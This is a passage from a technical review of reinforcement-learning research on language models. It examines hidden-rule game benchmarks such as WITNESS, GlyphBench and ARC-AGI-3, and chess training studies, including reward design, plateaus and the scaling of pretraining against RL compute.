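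The failures on KMP and Manacher are some evidence that unlearning did more than teach the models to withhold the algorithms. If it had only done that, a request for working code should have brought these two back as easily as Dijkstra, since all three are standard material. But the published tables don't give the original models' success rates on the same tasks with the same time limits. Without those rates, we can't tell whether Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed at KMP because unlearning made the method inaccessible, at least within 128 attempts, or because it couldn't write a fast enough KMP program even before unlearning.

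A more direct check would be a relearning test, which trains the unlearned model briefly on programming text that never mentions the algorithm and then repeats the 50 questions. If the model could answer them again, unlearning had not removed the algorithm. Test-time reinforcement learning also trains the unlearned model further, so it would be worth repeating the questions after it too.

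## Games whose rules must be discovered

Zhao and colleagues removed an algorithm from the model but stated the problem in full. A harder kind of task also leaves out the rules, so the model has to discover them by acting and observing the results. In one of the twenty text games in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, the opposite of what ordinary text would lead a model to expect.

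Reinforcement learning could raise a model's score on that game without making it any better at working out rules. Over many episodes, the model could store in its parameters that stealing lunches leads to promotion, which would be useless in a game where promotion depends on something else. To show that a model has become better at inferring rules, an experimenter has to test it on rules it wasn't trained on, not just on new layouts of the same game.

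### Known games with the rules deleted

The cheapest hidden-rule game is a known game without its instructions. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, made two of these. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target and cannot pull it back. The original Sokoban prompt explained pushing and the meaning of every symbol. The replacement, identical for both games, says that the player is P, should reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and can move up, down, left or right. A small Sokoban board in this notation, with dots for the floor, might look like this:

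```
######
#....#
#.PXO#
#....#
######
```

Moving right pushes the box (X) onto the target (O) and wins. A model that has read about Sokoban may recognise the game from the walls and the two unexplained symbols, and then have no rules to discover. In Frozen Lake, the letters H and G hint at a hole and a goal, and the game reports whether each move was legal, hit a wall or ended the game. In Sokoban, the stripped prompt is misleading because the box, not the player, has to reach the goal. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 7.5% of these Sokoban boards before any learning. Dong and colleagues then improved their models by training them on lessons the models had written about their own games. This training used no reward, so the gains are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

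*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a model on Minesweeper, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, with a binary reward for winning. The model was told the available actions but not the rules. After every five episodes, it compared won and lost games and wrote a rulebook, which went into its prompt for the next games. Its success rate peaked at 54% on Minesweeper, 97% on Frozen Lake and 84% on Sokoban. The untrained model scored 26% on Minesweeper and 79% on Frozen Lake, even with the true rules in its prompt.

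The trained model's lead must come from better play, because the untrained model already had the rules. Wang and colleagues instead take the lead as evidence that the model discovered them. The same objection applies to their transfer test, in which a model trained only on Frozen Lake reached 46.9% on Minesweeper while its parameters stayed fixed and its rulebook grew. Minesweeper is also so well known that the model may recognize it from a single number on the board.

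The rulebooks show that a model can win with a wrong rule. The Frozen Lake rulebook describes H both as a wall that the player cannot enter and as a hazard that kills a player who enters it. Either belief leads the model to avoid H, so the contradiction did not hurt its play.

Training worked only when the model wrote out its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues had it answer with only a move, the rollouts from a given board either all won or all lost, even in groups of 64, so the model learned nothing from GRPO.

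In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on games shown as images, once with the rules and once without. Without the rules, the model largely failed to improve at Sokoban and did worse at Frozen Lake and the number puzzle 2048, but it did better at Minesweeper. Meng and colleagues suggest that the revealed numbers in Minesweeper give enough feedback, and that the rule text may distract the model or make it too cautious.

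The Sokoban failure seems to contradict the 84% that Wang and colleagues reached. The most likely explanation is that their model had a rulebook, which let it carry written lessons from one game to the next, whereas the model in *Gym-V* was given at most its last few moves and had to learn the rules through changes to its parameters. The models and the form of the boards also differed.

Training on one game helped little with the others, except for Frozen Lake, the simplest. Meng and colleagues trained a model on each of the four games in turn and tested it on the other three. Scores on Frozen Lake rose by 26 to 45 points whichever other game the model had trained on. Every other gain was below 10 points, and training on Frozen Lake made the model slightly worse at 2048.

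### Witness: generating new rules

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles whose rules are generated by a program. The name comes from *The Witness*, a 2016 video game in which the player draws a line through a grid. In the test, the model draws a path from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths count. The model receives the board as text and has six actions. The actions that submit the path and restart the level are known in advance, but the model must discover which way each of the other four moves. When a submitted path breaks a rule, the game marks the cells where it went wrong.

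The generator starts from a rule idea described in ordinary language. It writes two independent programs for the rule and compares them on every possible path across a set of test boards. If the programs still disagree after four rounds of corrections, it drops the rule. If they agree, it checks that removing the rule makes more paths valid and that the rule differs from those already in the collection.

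Suppose a board has nine points in a three-by-three square, and the player must draw a path from one corner to the opposite one. Twelve paths do this without visiting a point twice, and ten of them pass through the centre. If the hidden rule is that the path must pass through the centre, a player who picked one of the twelve at random would be right five times in six and would learn almost nothing. The generator therefore discards levels that random play solves more than 0.4% of the time, and levels that simple greedy strategies solve. It also picks levels whose solutions contradict wrong theories a player is likely to form. For example, if a player of the nine-point game believed that the path had to be longer than the shortest possible path, a level whose solution is a shortest path through the centre would prove this wrong. These filters rejected 97% of the candidate levels.

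Ning and colleagues used 22 games for training and 8 for validation. Eight of the training games use published rules from *The Witness*. Four of the validation games combine training rules in new ways, and the other four use rules absent from training. Another 17 private games have new rules and 20 levels each. The novelty check covers only the collection's own rules, so a generated rule could still resemble something in pretraining text.

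### The score and the best models

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed when they also did not know the rules:

level score = min((human actions ÷ model actions)², 1.15)

An unsolved level scores zero. The headline score covers the first five levels of each game and weights each level by its number, so the weights add up to 15. A model that solves level 1 in as many actions as people did, takes twice as many on level 2 and fails level 3 scores 100 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 10. A cap also stops high efficiency on one level from making up for failure on another.

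Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 18 models on this measure, with 36.4. It solved 414 of 1,700 level slots (17 games, 20 levels, 5 runs), or 24%. A run ends at the first unsolved level, so the model never reached many of the other 76%. It solved almost five levels per run on average, which is about where the introductory levels end, and finished 2 of its 85 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro scored lower on the first five levels but finished 10 runs.

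These figures also depend on a ban on running code. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.6 to 68.1 in a set-up that allowed code, mostly because its programs searched for winning paths. When Ning and colleagues counted only levels where the model had chosen the moves itself, it scored 4.4.

### What training on Witness improved

They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on the 22 training games for 30 steps of a GRPO variant. Each step used eight episodes per game. The model earned 1 point per solved level and 0.5 for finishing all ten training levels, and lost 0.005 per turn. Every response in an episode received the same advantage.

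On the private games, training raised the score from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of solved levels from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. This closed about a tenth of the gap to Fable 5. A model that solved only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people did, would score 6.7. The trained model ran with its separate reasoning mode off, while Fable 5 ran with reasoning at full strength. With reasoning on, the untrained Qwen model scored 6.4 and solved 112 levels, so turning on reasoning helped about as much as training did. Running the trained model with reasoning on would show whether the two gains add up.

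Scores on the validation games also rose, both for new combinations of training rules and for new rules. Scores on the games with new rules started near zero and ended at about the same level as scores on the new combinations. A nine-billion-parameter model trained with the same settings did not improve, though other settings might have worked better for it.

Every Witness game requires the model to plan and draw a valid path as well as discover the rules, so its gains on new rules do not show that it became better at discovering rules. Ning and colleagues separated the two skills by putting the true rules in the prompt. The table gives scores on the first five levels of the validation games. The general advice covers the actions and how to test a hypothesis, but none of the game's rules.

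| Model | No help | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after 10 training steps | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |

The untrained model could barely use the rules even when it was given them. After ten training steps, being given the rules raised its score by almost 32 points, even though it often ran out of tokens before writing a plan. Training therefore mostly improved its ability to play by rules it knows. Its score without the rules rose less, from 8.0 to 15.9, and part of that gain probably also came from better planning, which helps when the model has guessed a rule correctly. Rule discovery now limits the model's score more than it did before training, and it limits Opus 5's score too.

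One training variant was meant to reward discovery more directly. It gave extra weight to responses that first proposed a rule the model still held at the end of a successful episode. This did no better than weighting all responses equally. Ning and colleagues point out that the model can also hold a wrong rule until the end.

Four outside benchmarks, run with reasoning on, give better evidence of a general gain in discovery. The model's score rose by 4.8 points on CipherBank (decoding invented ciphers), 3.4 on PhysGym (finding physical laws by experiment), 2.3 on WILT (finding a hidden rule by testing examples) and 6.1 on a test of whether a model looks for evidence against its own guess. The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.2, but only the gains on CipherBank and WILT were clearly above zero individually. These results come from the best of four checkpoints,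 and the others gained between 1.6 and 2.7 points on average. Without a comparison model trained on puzzles with stated rules, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having to discover the rules.

### GlyphBench: turning a board into text

A model can fail at a hidden-rule game because it misreads the board, which tokenization can cause in any grid puzzle. When Ning and colleagues replaced their text board with the raw grid of 64 × 64 cells, the untrained Qwen model's score fell from 6.4 to 1.0, while Opus 5's hardly changed.

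Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, studied this question across more than 360 game tasks. They draw each scene as a grid of Unicode characters, so objects that are adjacent in the game are adjacent in the text. A legend explains each symbol, a status line gives quantities such as health, and the actions have names. In the survival game Craftax, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with these grids, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text description. Each figure is an average of just five games, but the differences are large.

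They also trained a single four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 100 of the tasks. Training ran for 100 steps, each with 1,024 rollouts in groups of 32. On new instances of the same tasks, the average return rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. Separate runs on the game Snake showed that this kind of training is sensitive to its settings. Raising the learning rate from one millionth to five millionths increased the final return on the easy version from 0.587 to 0.900, but at ten millionths performance collapsed.

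The trained model also improved on Reasoning Gym puzzles, from 56.0% to 63.5%. Models trained by the same recipe on mathematics and code reached 62.3% and 59.0%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that training on games can transfer better than training on mathematics or code. However, the mathematics and code sets contained only 100 fixed problems each, so those models would have tried each problem about a thousand times, whereas a game can supply a new instance every time. This difference in variety could easily explain the 1.2-point lead over mathematics. Results on harder mathematics and software benchmarks were inconclusive.

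GlyphBench provides little evidence about rule discovery because its games come from genres that researchers have used for years, and the legend explains the symbols. Its results mainly concern how to present a game to a language model and whether training on many games at once helps on other tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known public test of rule discovery is ARC-AGI-3, a set of invented games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) prints the prompt, which tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but gives no rules. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest score by a frontier model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Witness uses the same scoring measure, which reflects efficiency as well as the number of levels solved.

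Scores have risen quickly since then. The Foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness (the software that feeds the game to the model and passes back its moves), which is the score to compare with earlier ones. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

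GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6 on the private Witness games, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a model can work out any set of hidden rules. The training that produced the rise is not public. It may have included reinforcement learning on invented games, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

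## Chess in general-purpose language models: a plateau

Unlike a game with hidden rules, chess is well covered in the training data of any language model. Its rules are centuries old, and the internet holds millions of recorded games as well as manuals and commentary. Small general-purpose models nevertheless play chess badly and lose track of which piece stands on which square. A researcher can attribute failure on an invented puzzle to a lack of relevant text, but chess shows that a model can lack a skill even when such text is plentiful.

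### Three small models and 19,200 positions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, applied GRPO to the purely pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They trained the models on puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site, in which one line of moves wins by force. They split the solutions into single moves, which gave 19,200 pairs of a position and its best move. Each prompt described the position, reminded the model how the pieces move, and listed every legal move. The test used 10,000 other puzzles, and a model had to find every move of the solution.

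They compared a binary reward, given only for the best move, with a dense reward equal to the estimated probability of winning after the chosen move. Under the dense reward, a move that left a 67% chance of winning received 0.67. The estimates came from a separate network with 270 million parameters, trained on 15 billion moves scored by the chess engine Stockfish. That network solves 95.4% of the puzzles by itself.

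The dense reward generally did better than the binary one, and better than supervised training on the best moves without reasoning. But every model levelled off at solving 25–30% of puzzles. A chess model with a playing strength of 1800, about that of a good club player, solves 66.5%.

The binary reward failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, even though random guessing would sometimes have received it. The eight prompts that Hwang and colleagues print list 35 legal moves on average, so a model choosing at random would pick the best move about 3% of the time. About a fifth of its groups of eight answers would then contain a success. Most of those successes would be luck, and GRPO would reinforce whatever text came before them. One of the printed Llama answers is a long string of unrelated words, including "Thanksgiving" and "Snapchat". The training objective also included a small bonus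 for varied text, which may have pushed a model that seldom received a reward towards nonsense.

Hwang and colleagues then tried to improve the models' reasoning before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama on about 1,000 chess analyses by OpenAI's o3 and repeated the reinforcement learning with the dense reward. The answers became much more thorough, but Qwen levelled off at an accuracy similar to before, and Llama did worse than it had without the analyses.

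### Does the model know where the pieces are?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lack basic chess knowledge and that reinforcement learning alone may be unable to supply it. One of their printed answers, from Qwen2.5-7B after both stages of training, supports the first half of this. The prompt gave the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which writes the board row by row from the top, with capital letters for White, small letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. The second row was

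```
pbp3pp
```

which means a black pawn, a bishop, a pawn, three empty squares and two pawns. The model read it as three pawns in a row, so it missed the bishop, although its chosen move was a capture by that same bishop. It then had White's queen recapture along a path that no queen can travel, after stating that the path was clear.

They also ran two tests on the models before any chess training. In the first, each model received a position and one to five legal moves and had to write the resulting position in FEN. All six models, three pretrained and three instruction-tuned, scored 0.0%.

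This zero is hard to interpret. Moving White's king's pawn two squares from the opening position changes two of the eight rows and the letter that marks whose turn it is. Some programs also record the square on which an opponent could capture the pawn in passing. If the checker required the whole string to match, as the task description implies, one wrong character would have failed the answer. Hwang and colleagues report neither the share of correct squares nor a result for copying the position. Either would distinguish a model that loses track of one piece from a model that cannot use the notation at all.

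The second test showed a position with two candidate moves and asked which was better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.7 | 52.4 |

The pretrained Llama model scored 12.7%, while guessing between the two moves would give 50%. If it had chosen a move every time, it would have needed to know chess to pick the worse one so consistently. More likely, it seldom gave an answer the checker could read. If it guessed and about a quarter of its answers were readable, it would get about that score.

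Instruction tuning mostly removes the format problem because the model now answers the question, so its score of 52.4% measures chess ability. That is about what guessing would get, and the test would need about 1,700 questions to distinguish it clearly from 50%. The low scores in the first column don't measure chess ability, so the diagnosis rests on the second column.

The second column fits the diagnosis, but Hwang and colleagues did not repeat the tests on the trained models, so we don't know whether board tracking stayed at zero while puzzle accuracy rose to 25–30%, or improved and then stalled. One could test their explanation directly by teaching a model to track the board, running the same reinforcement learning again and checking whether accuracy plateaued at a different level.

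### Short training, tell-tale symbols and repeated moves

The training was also short. At 128 positions per step, one pass through the data took 150 steps, in which the model wrote 153,600 answers, fewer than half as many as the model trained on Manufactoria wrote during its plateau. But success on Manufactoria had not yet risen sharply, whereas the chess curves had risen and flattened, so more of the same training might have brought only slow gains. A longer run would have settled this with little computation, since each run took 14 hours on four processors.

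The move notation may have inflated the 25–30%. Hwang and colleagues used the standard notation of chess books, which adds "+" to a move that gives check and "#" to one that gives checkmate. When a prompt lists the legal moves this way, a model can solve any mate-in-one puzzle by choosing a move marked "#", without knowing where any piece stands. One of their printed prompts lists Qg7# among the legal moves, and the trained 3-billion-parameter model chose it after describing it as "one possible capture method to conditional win the game".

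Accuracy dropped substantially when they switched to a notation that gives only a move's starting and finishing squares, such as e2e4. They suggest that models saw this notation less often in pretraining. The drop could equally well come from losing the "+" and "#" symbols, which mark check and checkmate in standard notation. Removing those symbols from standard notation would show which explanation is right. It made almost no difference whether they described the board as a FEN string or as the list of moves played so far. Without the list of legal moves, the models did not learn at all.

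*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes these clues by writing each move as its starting and finishing squares, and attributes part of the difficulty to poor exploration. Even a dense reward gives GRPO no signal if every answer in a group contains the same move. A model that gives one move a 90% probability will choose it in all eight answers about 43% of the time.

Their remedy, verbalized action masking, adds a list of allowed moves to the prompt. If a position has 35 legal moves and the model's first eight answers contain three different moves, none of them the best, the next prompt for that position allows only the other 32. The model tries again, for up to four rounds. It receives a penalty for choosing a move outside the list. The answers from each round form a separate GRPO group.

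With 100,000 training positions, masking gave higher puzzle accuracy than ordinary GRPO for both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The smaller model trained with masking also outperformed the larger one trained without it. In full games against a weak setting of Stockfish, masking reduced the average amount by which each move worsened the position. Exploration was evidently part of the problem, but the comparison does not isolate it completely because the masking prompt also described the allowed moves as a shortlist of often promising candidates, a hint that the ordinary prompt lacked.

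Zhang and colleagues also show that these models could sometimes find the right chess move before training. When they sampled eight answers to each training position, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model found the right move 5.73% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 8.90%. If all positions were equally hard, between a third and a half of the groups of eight answers would have contained a correct one. Because their test requires only one move per puzzle, their results do not show that masking breaks the plateau that Hwang and colleagues reported.

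### Explanations written backwards from the answer

Other researchers have given models chess knowledge before reinforcement learning. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, built a model called C1 from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned Manufactoria. Stockfish computed the winning line for each puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then received that line and hints such as the puzzle's tactical theme, and wrote four to ten sentences of analysis as if it were discovering the solution. C1 learned to imitate the analysis without seeing the hints.

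C1 solved more of the test puzzles as its training set grew, from about 20% with 8,000 explanations to 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000. Hwang and colleagues used 1,000 explanations, which came from o3's own attempts instead of an engine's solution, so their failure is weak evidence that imitation can't help.

Model size mattered much less. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% after the same imitation training, while an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Tang and colleagues did not train on chess solved 16.4%.

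Reinforcement learning on 39,585 new puzzles, with a binary reward and 32 answers per puzzle, then added 7.2 points, far less than the imitation stage had.

| Test puzzles | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 51.0 | 65.0 |
| Intermediate | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Advanced | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Expert | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| Grouped by tactical theme | 46.2 | 53.6 |
| All | 40.9 | 48.1 |

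Tang and colleagues suggest that the written analyses are unreliable on hard puzzles, which leaves less for the reward to improve. The expert tier has only 100 puzzles, so the four-puzzle fall there may be due to chance. The team also tried partial credit for moves that started or ended on the right square. With half credit, accuracy ended at 39.3%, below where it started. As on ordinary programming problems, partial credit did not improve on a binary reward for a model that already solved many of the tasks.

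C1's 48.1% is not comparable with the earlier 25–30%, because Tang and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if the first move is right. If C1 found each move of a two-move puzzle independently 48.1% of the time, it would completely solve 23% of such puzzles. The true figure is probably higher, since later moves are often easier than the first, but the 48.1% is not proof that C1 is the stronger solver. In C1's favour, its notation has no symbols that give away a checkmate.

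The "near-zero" starting score may also partly reflect invalid answers. Tang and colleagues say they list the legal moves in each position, and picking from 35 moves at random would solve about 26 of their 900 puzzles. Google's Gemma 3 27B solved none. A model that does worse than random picking is probably naming illegal moves or answering in a form the checker rejects, so some of what C1 gained from imitation may be the ability to give a valid answer.

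Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, trained Qwen3-8B in a similar order, first on chess discussions, then on games between language models, then with GRPO using rewards from Stockfish. The model rose from near the bottom of their rankings to first among the models that do not reason at length before answering. It also got better at naming the piece on a square and listing its legal moves, which it had not specifically practised. The strongest reasoning models were already almost perfect at that test in 2025, so not all language models have difficulty reading the board.

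### More legal moves, no better moves

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, separated move legality from move quality, which a puzzle score combines. He fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 positions with written explanations. He then replaced part of the explanation with silent reasoning steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back in as input instead of writing a word, and finally applied reinforcement learning. In a separate branch, he applied reinforcement learning to the model with written explanations.

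The table gives results on 100 test positions.

| Model | Legal moves | Engine's best move | False claims of checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38 | 9 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Silent reasoning | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| Silent reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 61 | 9 | 0 |

The reward was −1 for an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate. For other legal moves it was e^(−loss/120), where the loss is how much worse the move was than the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move earned 1, a move 1.2 pawns worse earned about 0.37, and one that lost a knight for nothing earned about 0.08. Even a bad legal move earned more than an illegal one, so legality was the easiest thing to improve. The reward also favored better legal moves, but the model did not learn to find them.

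Kshirsagar treats 9–10% as the score of a random legal player, assuming that a position offers about ten legal moves. With 35 legal moves, a random player would score about 3%, so the models probably chose slightly better than at random. Reinforcement learning still did not improve their choice among legal moves. Before reinforcement learning, 10 of the silent model's 48 legal moves matched the engine's choice, and afterwards 9 of 61 did. On the 42 positions where both versions played a legal move, the median difference in quality was zero.

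The silent steps do not seem to be the explanation either. Replacing them with one fixed vector or with random noise left legality almost unchanged, both before and after reinforcement learning. Each version of the model was trained only once and evaluated on a small test, so the individual percentages are uncertain. For instance, a larger test with 1,000 positions found five false claims of checkmate, while the small one found none.

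### A language model connected to an engine

By October 2026, one small model had gone far beyond this level. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and estimates its playing strength at 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. The paper estimates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201.

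QUEEN joins a general language model, SmolLM3-3B, to a chess network with 240 million parameters that plays at a near-superhuman level without search. New connecting layers let the language model draw on the chess network's internal activity. At first, Bhaskar and colleagues trained only these layers and new tokens for the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, keeping both original networks fixed. A program generated the training questions and checked the answers. The questions progressed from which pieces stand on a given line to which pieces attack a square after up to eight moves. Hwang and colleagues had found that their models could not track the board in this way.

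After learning to read the board and training on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model still recommended poor and illegal moves. Bhaskar and colleagues improved it over seven further rounds of training, each using about 400,000 positions. For each position, the model proposed three promising moves and analysed the board after each one. It then combined the analyses into an explanation of which move was best and why the others were worse, and trained on that explanation. Looking one move ahead gives a better answer than the model's immediate one, so each round teaches the model to give the better answer directly. The seven rounds raised its strength from 1782 to 2697.

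A small language model can therefore get past the plateau, but QUEEN did so with a built-in chess engine and training by imitation, whereas Hwang and colleagues relied on a reward. The large commercial models also play far better than the 2025 models did. In *ChessArena*, no language model could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and has a rating of about 1600 on Lichess. The developers of the commercial models have not published how they improved them, so reinforcement learning may have contributed. In the small models, reinforcement learning has added a few points of accuracy or made more of the moves legal, and most of the skill came from an engine's solutions. It is easier to study how much chess a model must know before rewards can do more in models trained from scratch on chess games, because the experimenter controls that knowledge.

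## Chess models trained from scratch: what pretraining leaves for reinforcement learning

Hwang and colleagues attributed the plateau in general-purpose models to weak chess knowledge, but they could not vary how much chess those models had seen. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models from scratch, gave some hundreds of times as much pretraining as others, and measured what reinforcement learning then added to each.

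### Games, search trees and puzzles

The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and learned to predict the next move in human games played on Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a marker for special cases such as castling, check and checkmate. The full dataset has 54 billion tokens, or nearly 200 million games if a typical game has 35 moves a side. The vocabulary has 81 tokens and no words, so the training data could not include written explanations of chess.

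A short supervised stage then taught the models to search before answering. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a 200-million-parameter model from the same pretraining proposed eight first moves and several continuations of each, usually about five moves long. A program merged continuations that began with the same moves into a tree and wrote out its branches one after another. A chess engine such as Stockfish picked the best continuation, and the models learned to write the tree followed by that continuation as the answer.

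One published trace starts from a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on f7 with the queen. The model tries knight moves, bishop moves and castling, and finds the mate. In one branch, it first retreats the knight that protects the queen, still marks the capture on f7 as checkmate, and then has a black knight take the queen. Nothing checks the moves inside a trace, so the model has to judge them itself.

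Reinforcement learning used GRPO with groups of eight answers on 62,300 puzzles, 70% of them from the two easiest of five difficulty tiers. The model wrote one search, then played its moves while the program supplied the opponent's replies. It earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The prompt gave only the moves played so far, with no list of legal moves, so the model had to write any checkmate marker itself. The marker therefore could not give away the answer the way it could in the puzzles that Hwang and colleagues used.

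### What the starting models had seen

Shen and colleagues replayed every pretraining game and deleted any that passed through a position in the training puzzles or the test, so no test position appeared in the pretraining data. The puzzles still used familiar tactics, since forks and back-rank mates are common in human games.

The set-up also allows more precise measurement of near-zero skills than Manufactoria, where 12,800 failures could only put an upper limit on the starting model's success rate. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, so an experimenter can compute the probability the model gives each one, including moves it would almost never play. If the model reasons before moving, the experimenter has to average these probabilities over sampled searches, and Shen and colleagues used 128 per puzzle.

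The supervised stage complicates this history because the engine's choices gave the models information that human games do not contain, and the smaller models imitated a larger model's searches. Before reinforcement learning began, the models had therefore learned from players stronger than their own pretraining would have made them.

All of the starting models scored above zero on a set of puzzles before any reinforcement learning, according to the model card for their public release, pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*.

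| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.53 billion | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| 50 million | 0.23 billion | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| 50 million | 4.6 billion | 18.4% | 60.9% |
| 200 million | 0.27 billion | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| 200 million | 53 billion | 36.5% | 81.0% |
| 680 million | 0.08 billion | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| 680 million | 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

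A large model with little training did worse than the smallest model in the table. Even the weakest model solved some puzzles, so GRPO always had correct answers to learn from.

### A formula for the score after training

The main experiment combined four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) with 8 to 11 amounts of pretraining each. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to 36 of these combinations:

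R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is pass@1 on the third and fourth difficulty tiers, which cover puzzles rated from 1600 to 2400.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- L is the pretraining loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token in human games kept out of its training. A lower loss means better prediction.
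- C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, in arithmetic operations. It is estimated as 10 × N × the number of tokens in all prompts and answers.
- C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ operations.
- f(L) is the score at the reference amount, and g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

When C is a tenth of the reference amount, the bracket equals −1 and the score is f − g. Weaker pretraining hurts by lowering both f and g.

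The fitted function, f = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L), is very steep. It gives 24% of puzzles solved at a loss of 0.50 and 43% at a loss of 0.45. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 13.5% and 16.5% for a typical four-token human move. A separate fit to the scores before reinforcement learning gives about 10% and 17% of puzzles solved, so a 7-point gap between two starting models grows to 19 points after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

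The gain g per tenfold increase in C rises linearly with the logarithms of the pretraining token count T and the parameter count N. When Shen and colleagues refitted the formula, leaving out one model size at a time, a tenfold increase in T added between 1.6 and 1.9 points to g, and a tenfold increase in N added between 0.4 and 1.4. If a model pretrained on 2 billion tokens gained 5 points for each tenfold increase in C, one of the same size pretrained on 20 billion would gain nearly 7.

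Pretraining loss closely predicted the order of the models' later scores. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 at a reference amount of 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score.

However, these later scores come from a straight line fitted to each run, and the line can extend well past the data. According to the notes on Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*, the released checkpoints from the same study, the 50-million-parameter runs went no further than 2,000 steps. At 2,048 answers per step, such a run uses less than a tenth of the reference amount even if every answer reaches the 3,072-token limit. The 0.99 for the smaller models is therefore an extrapolation, which assumes that each tenfold increase in training keeps raising the score by the same amount.

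That assumption must eventually fail, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues treat the straight line as an approximation of the middle of an S-shaped curve. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings on the first four tiers ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

Within the range of the data, the formula predicts well. When one run at a time was left out of the fit, the typical error on its scores was 1.9 points, or 1.0 if the formula used the run's measured loss instead of a loss estimated from N and T. Leaving out all runs of the largest size raised the error to 4.8 points, so predictions for still larger models deserve less trust. The formula predicts the overall level of a curve much better than its shape. For a typical run left out of the fit, with an estimated loss, the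 run's own average would have described its curve better than the formula did. Shen and colleagues respond that this comparison is harsh because many of the curves are nearly flat.

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) also found evidence that earlier checkpoints can help predict later performance. They varied the supervised chess data given to a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the amount of pretraining. Accuracy, hallucination rates and reasoning quality after the supervised stage all helped to predict performance after reinforcement learning.

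### Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can use the formula to decide when to stop pretraining. When the budget is small, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning improves a weak model too little. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best measured share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted formula puts the best share at about 20% for budgets where a 50-million-parameter model is the best size, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. The predicted score changes little near these optima, so the upward trend is more certain than any single percentage.

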